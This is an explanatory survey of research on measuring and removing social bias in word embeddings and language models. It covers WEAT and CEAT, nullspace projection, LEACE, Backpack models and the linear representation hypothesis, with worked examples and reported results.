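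They repeated the English experiments with words from the tests used on the programs. For WinoBias this was simple. One pair of lists was its stereotypically male and female jobs, and the other was "he" and "him" against "she" and "her".

For hate speech, they used PMI to find the words most typical of hateful tweets, harmless tweets, and tweets aimed at men or women, then chose among them by hand. The hateful list included "idiot" and "stupid", and the harmless list included "thanks" and "win". They also added a test of racial bias, which compared tweets that a separate language model judged to sound white with tweets it judged to sound African American. The first group's word list included "awesome", and the second group's included "bruh".

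They made 45 embeddings at different levels of bias for each comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two:

| Program and bias | Embedding | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with its standard words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Coreference, gender | FastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
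| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, gender | FastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Hate speech, race | FastText | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The objection was right for coreference, where matching the words raised the correlation from almost zero to very strong for both kinds of embedding. But matching did little for hate speech, where only one of the twelve matched correlations, the 0.33, was statistically significant. One significant result in twelve could easily be luck.

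Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resolution and hate speech detection depend on words in different ways. WinoBias tests which job a program links to a pronoun, and WEAT with matched words measures nearly the same thing. A tweet that contains a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech, so a detector has to use the rest of the sentence, which WEAT doesn't measure.

Part of the problem may also be that a hate-speech detector can be biased in more than one way. Suppose the vectors associate African American English with hatefulness. The detector will then flag more tweets written in it, catching more real abuse (higher recall) but also raising more false alarms (lower precision). The same bias therefore affects the recall and precision gaps between groups in opposite directions, and F1, which combines the two measures, may hardly change. For both gender and race, the matched correlations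 for precision and recall all had the expected signs, but they were too small to be useful.

The strong coreference result is also narrower than it appears. Katô and Miyao used the matched lists (with some similar words added) both to choose which words to move and to measure the bias. They changed how close "physician" was to "he" and "she", measured that change, and found that the program's answers changed with it. This is good evidence that the program uses these associations, but weaker evidence that WEAT can predict which of two unedited embeddings will produce the fairer program. The edited embeddings also covered a wide range of bias, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

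A low score doesn't guarantee a fair program either. When matched WEAT was 0, the program's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. Some of the bias presumably came from outside the embeddings, such as from the text used to train the program.

### Language models with vectors that depend on context

In a language model, a word's vector changes with the sentence, so the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) adapts WEAT by measuring each word in many contexts. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared CEAT and two other measures with the behaviour of 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They looked at how often toxicity detectors built on the models wrongly flagged texts that mentioned a particular group, and at the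 sentiment, toxicity and stereotypes in text the models generated.

For CEAT, the correlations with toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.42 to 0.67. The other two measures did no better overall, and they use the probabilities a model gives to words or sentences, so they don't measure geometry. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes this as a general shift in the meaning of "intrinsic", which originally referred to scores computed only from the embedding space but, with language models, has come to cover some kinds of task performance too.

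Matching the words in the bias measure to the behavior being tested also helped here, though unevenly. CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with toxic and non-toxic words, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For racial differences in the same kind of text, the correlation stayed at 0.41. The 0.91 comes from at most 12 models, because the team left out those that weren't suited to writing text. The models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which could affect both the CEAT scores and the differences in toxicity.

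In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) avoided that last problem by training one model, RoBERTa, in several ways. They compared CEAT with a probe that predicts gender from the model's activations. The probe's score, called compression, is higher when gender is easier to predict.

On coreference, compression accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the F1 gap, and CEAT for 25 percent. However, the team used only four versions of the training data, repeating each with different random seeds, and the results fall into two groups. Models trained on the two versions that included gender-swapped copies of sentences had an average compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points. Models trained on the other two had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points. Compression clearly separates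 the two groups, but these results don't show how well it would rank models that are more alike.

In the second task, which was to predict people's occupations from their biographies, compression accounted for 0.1 to 35 percent of the variation in the system's bias, depending on which of nine bias measures the team used. CEAT never accounted for more than 8 percent.

Another experiment with the biographies helps explain the weaker result. In the original model, the gap in recall between women and men in an occupation correlated at 0.76 with the share of women in it. After the team discarded biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation fell to 0.32. Compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, so gender was still easy to read. When the team kept the model's internal layers fixed and retrained only its final layer on the original biographies, the correlation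 rose back to 0.70.

The team also trained only a final layer on balanced biographies, on top of an unchanged RoBERTa model. This reduced the system's bias too, although the vectors were exactly the same as before, so no measure of those vectors alone could have predicted the change. But a probe can indicate that a system that looks fair may become biased again when someone retrains part of it.

The choice of text matters even when the model stays the same. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reports that compression accounted for 57 percent of the variation in one measure of occupation bias when computed on biographies from that task, but only 2.5 percent when computed on WinoBias sentences.

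Extrinsic measures can be unstable as well. Orgad and Belinkov tested one system on two versions of the same biographies. With the original mix of men and women, the gap in precision correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in an occupation. With equal numbers of men and women, the correlation was −0.89. An intrinsic measure can't agree with both results. A low correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic measures may therefore mean that the vectors are uninformative, that the test of the system is poor, or that the two kinds measure different things.

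Other studies found closer links. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that some intrinsic measures, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with bias in occupation prediction, while others correlated less. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, changed its bias in later tasks. That result supports the claim that the model used those embeddings, but it does not establish a fixed relationship between the size of the bias in the vectors and in the task.

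### Asking the model instead of measuring its vectors

Many companies don't let outsiders see their models' vectors. Bai, Wang and colleagues therefore developed a test that needs only a model's answers (*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, 2025). They give the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and ask it to assign one to each word in a list that includes "wedding" and "office". The score is 1 if every word goes to the stereotypical name and −1 if every word goes to the other.

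The team then compared how well this test and an embedding measure predicted decisions. In the same prompt, GPT-4 completed the word test, wrote short profiles of two people, and chose between them, such as who should lead a management workshop and who should lead a wedding workshop. For the embedding measure, the team applied a version of WEAT to vectors from a separate OpenAI embedding model, because it had no access to GPT-4's own.

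The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the results for 617 decisions:

| Predictor | Change in the odds of a discriminatory decision for each extra point | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Word-association prompt | × 2.68 | 0.097 |
| Embedding measure | × 1.36 | 0.015 |

The two predictors use different scales, so the pseudo-R² is the fairer comparison. It measures how much better the predictions fit than the average rate of discriminatory decisions would, from 0 (no better) to near 1 (almost perfect). The embedding measure had a real but tiny relationship with the decisions. The prompt predicted them better, but still weakly. Even when GPT-4 showed no bias on the word test, the fitted equation gives a 61 percent chance of a discriminatory decision.

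The comparison also favoured the prompt in two ways. The prompt tested GPT-4 itself, while the vectors came from another model. GPT-4 also did both tasks in one prompt, so its answers to the word test were in its context when it made the decision and could have influenced that decision. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word test, which may make them less like decisions in real use. They also found that prompts predicted decisions better than embeddings did in an open model, Llama3-Chat-8B.

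The form of the question also affected how biased GPT-4 appeared. It made fewer biased decisions when asked for a yes or no about one person than when asked to choose between two people. A single score for the model's vectors can't predict both results without information about the question.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies found weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), while others found stronger ones when people adapted a model through prompts or used it to write summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same metric to a pre-trained model and to the tasks it is prompted to do, and finds that bias can carry over from the model to the tasks. Using one metric removes the mismatch that Katô and Miyao objected to, but this comparison is closer to predicting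 behaviour from other behaviour than from geometry.

### What a developer can infer

Intrinsic measures were most informative when they used the same words or text as the task and the task depended directly on the association they measured. Matched WEAT met both conditions on WinoBias but only the first on hate speech, where its correlations stayed small.

Suppose a developer is building a coreference program on word2vec and finds that "physician" is much closer to "he" than to "she", with the reverse for "secretary". She has good reason to expect errors on sentences about female physicians, and to expect fewer if she adjusts the word vectors to reduce these differences. She can't tell from the embedding's bias score how large the gap in accuracy between genders will be, or conclude that a score of 0 makes the program fair. If a colleague uses the same vectors in a hate-speech detector, he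 can learn very little from the score about whom the detector will treat unfairly.

A developer has to build and test several versions of a system to find out whether an intrinsic measure works for a new task, which is the work the measure was supposed to save. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that testing the application directly may be no harder than searching for a setup in which WEAT works.

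WEAT could still save time once a developer has shown that its scores correlate with bias in her program. Katô and Miyao trained 216 coreference programs at about 1.25 hours each on a graphics processor, or about 270 hours total, while computing WEAT took about two hours on nine ordinary processors. The developer could use WEAT to narrow a hundred candidate embeddings to five, then build and test a program with each.

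## Does removing a direction remove the behaviour?

If an embedding places "nurse" near "she" and "captain" near "he", one way to correct it is to find the gender direction and delete it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. The words then no longer differ along that direction. A system built on the vectors may still treat men and women differently, because other directions contain some information about gender and later training can reintroduce the bias.

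### Deleting the gender direction

The team started from ten pairs of words, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and computed the difference within each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, so the team took the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them and called it g. With g scaled to length 1, the correction for a word vector w is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The subtraction moves the word's position along g to zero. Here is an invented example in which positive positions are female:

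g = (0.6, 0.8)

nurse = (2, 1), receptionist = (1.8, −0.1), captain = (−2, −1)

For "nurse", w · g = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so nurse′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The same calculation gives receptionist′ = (1.2, −0.9) and captain′ = (−0.8, 0.6). All three new vectors have a dot product of 0 with g.

Words such as "queen" and "brother" are gendered by definition, so the team left them out of this step. It then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until every neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally close to both. The team acknowledged that this adjustment also erases a useful distinction, since only "grandfather" is used as a verb meaning to exempt from a new regulation.

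Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6 percent after it. The answer to he : doctor :: she : ? changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. These are all intrinsic measures.

### What stays behind

In the toy example, nurse′ and receptionist′ still point the same way and captain′ points the opposite way, so sorting the words by whether the first number is positive recovers their old genders perfectly.

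In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found the same thing in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, according to the original vectors, and clustered the corrected vectors into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table includes a second method, GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors that concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop it.

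| Test | Direction deleted: before | Direction deleted: after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers former gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Deleting the gender direction g changes how close each word is to "he" and "she" and leaves most other similarities intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is more likely to come from these similarities than from closeness to a pronoun. A résumé screener trained on biased hiring records could learn them without using pronouns.

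They did not build such a screener, and their choice of the most strongly gendered words made gender easier to recover. Some of what remains may also be ordinary meaning, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. Still, their result shows that a score of zero along g is poor evidence that gender has been removed.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

If gender lies along many directions, one can keep deleting until none is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way to do this called iterative nullspace projection:

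1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction that the probe relies on, with the same formula as before.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing.

Directions learned this way work better than directions that people choose. A linear classifier identified gender in GloVe vectors 54.4 percent of the time after ten learned deletions, compared with 80.7 percent after ten deletions based on word pairs such as she–he. After 35 learned deletions, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, which is about chance. A small neural network, which can detect nonlinear patterns, still reached 85.0 percent.

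The team also tested a program that predicts people's occupations from biographies, using vectors from Google's language model BERT. After 300 rounds of deletion and retraining of the final layer, the typical gap in recall between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, so about half of it remained. Accuracy also fell, from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

Part of that damage is avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single deletion, along the line between the two groups' average vectors, blocks linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of deletion and disturbs the remaining similarities less.

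The averages matter because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If men's and women's vectors have the same average, every linear probe gives the two groups the same average score. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected error than a constant guess, by any of the usual (convex) measures, if and only if the averages are equal. Its method, also called LEACE, finds the smallest edit that makes them equal.

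A case with two numbers shows how this edit differs from plain deletion. Suppose that both numbers average zero over everyone, that their variances are 2 and 1, and that their covariance is 1. Men and women differ on average only in the first number. Plain deletion sets the first number to 0, at an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with the second number, which is the best linear guess at the first. The average squared change is then 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1, half as much. The second number has no average gender difference, so a copy of it has none either. In general the formula is

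r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall average, W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE reduced the recall gap in occupation prediction from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But refitting the occupation classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158. The guarantee does not rule this out, even though the classifier was linear.

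LEACE's guarantee covers all the biographies together, not each occupation separately. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for female surgeons and male nurses, and −1 for male surgeons and female nurses, with equal numbers of each. Men and women both average 0, so LEACE leaves this number unchanged, even though it identifies gender perfectly among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes a global guarantee from one that holds within each group relevant to the task. Recall gaps compare men and women in the same occupation, so a global guarantee doesn't rule them out.

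The same example shows another way the guarantee fails. A nonlinear program could first classify someone as a surgeon or a nurse, then infer gender from the sign of the number. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear programs of this sort.

Researchers have since tried to block nonlinear probes as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brings probes close to chance in some settings, including gender in GloVe, and its protection gets stronger as it keeps fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) traces how much usefulness is lost as protection increases. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether they have removed a concept or only made it harder to recover. Its own guarantee holds under stated conditions about the whole population of vectors.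 The LEACE researchers suspect that no general solution exists, because in the worst case a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Deleting information to find out what a model uses

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used deletion to test which readable properties BERT relies on. They applied nullspace projection to its final activations and measured how well it still predicted words. Without any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94 percent of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

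| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, property deleted | Word prediction, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
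| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe can read where phrases begin and end, but deleting that information did not harm the model's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information harmed them a great deal, especially for small grammatical words. In one sentence the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", and in another from "of" to "say".

The result for phrases is narrower than it looks because BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is also why it was right so often. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 percent before any directions were removed. Removing the directions that encode the ends of phrases then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Earlier layers may also have finished using the information before the final layer.

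An unchanged output can also mislead because a model can rebuild deleted information. When researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The deletion removed only what was linearly readable, and later layers evidently recovered much of the part-of-speech information from what remained.

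Deleting too much causes the opposite error. Removing the 45 classes took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the table shows how much damage deleting 585 dimensions at random does. When the LEACE researchers repeated the experiment on another dataset with 18 word classes, nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some class information, while LEACE removed only 17. Switching to LEACE also moved the layer where deletion hurt most from the sixth to the eleventh. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that accuracy on nouns fell by 16 points with nullspace projection and not at all with LEACE, but accuracy on words such as "the" fell by at least 67 points with either method.

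There is still strong evidence that language models use part of speech. The LEACE paper removed part-of-speech information from each layer in turn in seven models, so that no later layer could restore it in linear form. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions of the same size had no effect. A cruder method raised the error to 3.24, so using it alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

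### Does a corrected model stay corrected?

Companies often fine-tune a general model for their own task. Correcting the original model once would save a lot of work if the correction carried over to every system built from it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a correction carries over, using the language model RoBERTa. They projected out a bias subspace at various strengths, fine-tuned the model to predict occupations, and measured bias before and after fine-tuning.

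The projection reduced RoBERTa's preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, but the fine-tuned system's bias hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even when the projection was applied at 50 times the normal strength, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the pattern in the uncorrected system.

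Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the ratio of women's recall to men's was 6.5 percent higher. Reducing the original model's bias by as much as the projection did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio. The original model mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments, but still less than the data.

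Balancing the data does not reliably reduce bias either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men and women in each occupation, the bias of the fine-tuned system barely changed, although balancing helped in similar experiments by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov.

Other kinds of correction have lasted better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that models fine-tuned to reduce bias, then fine-tuned again for a new task, were less biased than models that had skipped the first step. This held for hate speech detection, toxicity detection and coreference resolution. This approach retrains the model instead of deleting a direction, which may be why more of the effect survives.

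Many systems now adapt a model by prompting it, which leaves its weights unchanged, so the model can't relearn or unlearn anything. *Bias after Prompting* found strong correlations between the biases of a base model and its prompted versions for gender, age, appearance and socioeconomic status, and moderate ones for nationality, religion and sexual orientation. None of the debiasing prompts it tested worked consistently.

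One option is to correct for bias while the finished model runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using language models that judge job candidates. Simple anti-bias instructions had worked in simplified tests but failed when the tests included realistic details. The models then favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. They found race and gender directions using a simple synthetic dataset, then neutralised those directions in the models' activations during each decision. Bias usually fell below 1 percent and always fell below 2.5 percent, and the models mostly kept their performance.

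That is the clearest case here of a deletion that removed a behaviour. The edit applied to the same model that made the decision, with no training in between. (Adding vectors to activations, the more common form of steering, raises separate problems of reliability.)

### A model built for editing

The models in these experiments were not designed for editing, and a transformer's later layers can change what an edit does. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model designed so that researchers can trace the effect of an edit.

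A Backpack gives every word 16 "sense vectors", which are fixed like word2vec vectors. These do not match dictionary senses. One sense of "science" promotes words such as "fiction" and "denial", and another promotes "replication" and "citation". A transformer reads the text and gives each sense of each word a weight α, which is never negative. The model's score for a possible next word y is then

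score(y) = sum of α × (u_y · s) over every sense vector s in the text so far

where u_y is the output vector for y. Editing a sense vector does not alter the weights, so the effect on the score is simple arithmetic.

Suppose one sense of "nurse" has a dot product of 3 with "she" and 1 with "he". In a sentence where its weight is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 to the gap between their scores, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by e, or about 2.7. With a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.4 and multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Deleting the sense removes exactly these contributions, which vary in size with the context but always favour "she".

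Hewitt and colleagues inspected a trained Backpack and noticed that sense 10 of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" carried the gender stereotype. They gave the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They divided the larger probability by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1.

| Model and edit | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 |
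| Backpack, sense 10 deleted | 2.88 |
| Backpack, best fraction of sense 10 deleted for each occupation | 2.16 |
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 |
| Transformer, he–she direction deleted from the occupation's embedding | 6.72 |

Deleting sense 10 entirely removed 44 percent of the excess over 1, and tuning the edit raised that to 65 percent. Deletion in the transformer removed 5 percent. The comparison slightly favours the Backpack, because the transformer lost only one direction, and only from its token embeddings. The prompts were very simple, with one occupation in each. The Backpack was also less biased to begin with, for reasons the team could not explain.

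"Backpack Language Models" describes another edit, which removed the component that pointed to "Apple" from the sense vectors of "MacBook" and put "HP" in its place. The model then wrote fluent sentences in which HP made the MacBook. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't measure how often the edit works.

Backpacks take longer to train than transformers. The largest has 170 million parameters but predicts ordinary web text only as well as a transformer with 124 million. It scored 76.3 percent on a test of English grammar, compared with 81.9 percent for the transformer, although it was better at predicting words that depend on distant context. Hewitt and colleagues could not say whether Backpacks would perform as well as transformers at larger sizes.

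Later work has extended the design without settling that question. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied it to Chinese. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, automated the choice of what to edit. Their method takes one plain statement, such as one naming a country's capital, and adjusts about 10 of roughly 800,000 sense vectors. They tested whether the model got the point right in longer, more natural passages, while allowing almost no loss in its general ability to predict text. Success rates rose by 4.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the next best method.

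They also used these edits to improve an ordinary transformer. They computed how the edits changed a small Backpack's output scores, then added the same changes to the scores of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger. Under the strictest limit on side effects, this improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for fine-tuning GPT-J directly. Because the method changes only GPT-J's output scores, it doesn't require knowing where GPT-J represents the concept.

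## Do large language models keep concepts as directions?

Most methods for reading or editing a language model depend on knowing where it represents a concept, and they usually assume that each concept has a direction in the model's activations. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found that two new papers used the phrase in 2022 and 447 did in 2025.

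In its simplest form, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes out, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the text. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a version with strengths:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each v is a vector of length 1 in one concept's direction, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present.

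*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Good counterexamples count against the strong form, but Lee and colleagues point out that almost nothing could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a concept that isn't a direction wasn't one of the "some".

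A linear probe may also fail because it tests for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Nanda and others on a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the probes were trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99 percent.

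Many practical uses require only the weak form. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering can work even if linearity is approximate and local, as long as adding a vector at some point in the model has a predictable effect. But listing everything a model represents by listing its directions requires something close to the strong form.

### Directions for reading and directions for writing

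*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made the hypothesis precise for the last step of a language model, where the final activation h and the output vectors u determine each word's score. A concept can be a direction in the space of activations or in the space of output vectors. In the output space, gender is a direction if u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and all similar differences point the same way. The score of "queen" exceeds that of "king" by h · (u_queen − u_king), so we can use this direction to read from h which gender the next word is likely to have.

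In the context space, one compares the model's final activations for whole texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If the differences between such pairs all point the same way, their shared direction is the context direction for gender. Park and colleagues prove that adding it to the final activation h makes female words more likely relative to male ones, without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the next word is French or English. This makes the direction useful for steering the model.

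The output direction and the context direction need not be the same, and ordinary cosine similarity can't show how they are related. A toy model with two dimensions shows why. In model A, the output direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language, from English to French, is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. To make model B, replace every output vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every final activation (x, y) with (x, y − x). The scores stay the same:

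x(a + b) + (y − x)b = xa + yb

Models A and B therefore give every word the same probability after every text. But in model B the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor the angles in A over those in B. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

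The angle matters if someone wants to edit model B. Adding the output direction for gender, (1, 0), to an activation also makes French more likely, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. The context direction for gender is (1, −1). Adding it changes only gender, because its dot product is 1 with the output direction for gender and 0 with the output direction for language.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues suggest measuring angles so that concepts which can vary independently, like gender and language, are perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product. To estimate it, they assume that learning that a randomly chosen word is French gives little information about whether it is masculine or feminine. This leads to

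⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose the two numbers in model A's output vectors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In model B, the variances are then 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so

C⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 2]

With this matrix, the inner product of the gender direction (1, 0) and the language direction (1, 1) is 0, as it was in model A. Multiplying C⁻¹ by the output direction (1, 0) also gives the context direction, (1, −1). The inner product therefore converts a direction for reading into a direction for writing, so one can find the writing direction from a list of word pairs.

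The team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy set. For 26 of the concepts, the difference within a word pair lined up with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The team then added the context direction for gender to the final activation for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and when they added more of the direction, "king" dropped out of the top five. Across similar prompts, adding the direction hardly changed how likely "King" was relative to "king".

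The change to "queen" is not very surprising, because a vector chosen for its large dot product with u_queen − u_king raises the score of "queen" relative to "king". The lack of side effects is more interesting, but it may have little to do with meaning. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, and that rescaling by the covariance can bring them closer to perpendicular. A blog post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, argues similarly against both the 2023 paper and its sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to more than 900 categories such as "animal" and "mammal".

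The theory also covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that researchers usually find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained why.

### Vector addition inside a language model

The king–queen sum adds the same vector to different words. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the same operation inside GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model an example question about a capital city, followed by "What is the capital of Poland?", and applied the unembedding matrix after each layer to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word was "Poland", and from layer 19 on it was "Warsaw".

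The change came from a vector that the feed-forward network in layer 19, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately, had added to the activation. To test whether this added vector meant "Warsaw" or something more like "capital of", the team put it into the model while the model processed meaningless text that repeated "table mug free China". The model's top word changed from "China" to "Beijing".

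They repeated this with many countries, and with vectors for capitalizing a word and putting a verb into the past tense. In each case they replaced the output of several late feed-forward networks with one vector taken from a single example. The right answer became the top word for 21.3 percent of capitals, 53.5 percent of capitalizations and 7.8 percent of past tenses. These rates are low, but the prompts contained no hint of the task, and the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third. When the method failed, the vector most often had no real effect.

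The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, and played no role when the answer was already in the prompt. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalization vector worked well but the other two had weaker effects. GPT-2 Medium therefore sometimes uses the arithmetic familiar from word embeddings, but this does not explain how language models recall facts in general.

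### Relations as linear maps

Adding a fixed vector moves every point by the same amount, so it can't bring two different points together. Suppose the first number in a musician's vector stands for the instrument and the second for everything else. Two trumpeters at (1, 3) and (1, −2) are 5 apart, and they will still be 5 apart after the same vector is added to both. A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero moves both to (1, 0), which could stand for "trumpet".

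Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such maps can replace part of a model's computation. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they approximated the model's path from the subject's activation s in a middle layer to the final activation o as

o ≈ βWs + b

The researchers calculated how small changes in s would change o in the full model for eight examples, then averaged the results to get W, rather than training W to give the right answers. This average underestimates the size of the changes, and the factor β corrects for that. They then checked how often the map and the full model produced the same first token for new subjects.

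For 48 percent of the 47 relations tested, a linear map agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. The full map matched GPT-J better than adding a fixed vector did. For some relations, no linear method worked. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but the best linear method matched its answers no more than 6 percent of the time.

To test whether the model uses these relations in the same form, the team inverted the maps to calculate how Miles Davis's activation would have to change for the map to produce "guitar". They then made that change and checked whether GPT-J answered "guitar". Such edits tended to work better for relations with more accurate maps, with a correlation of 0.84 when the team chose the settings that made the edits most effective.

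The maps can also recover facts that a model doesn't state. The team wrote prompts that twice gave a false capital, such as Oslo for England, and then asked GPT-J to complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2 percent of the time, but applying the map to its activation for the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54 percent of the time.

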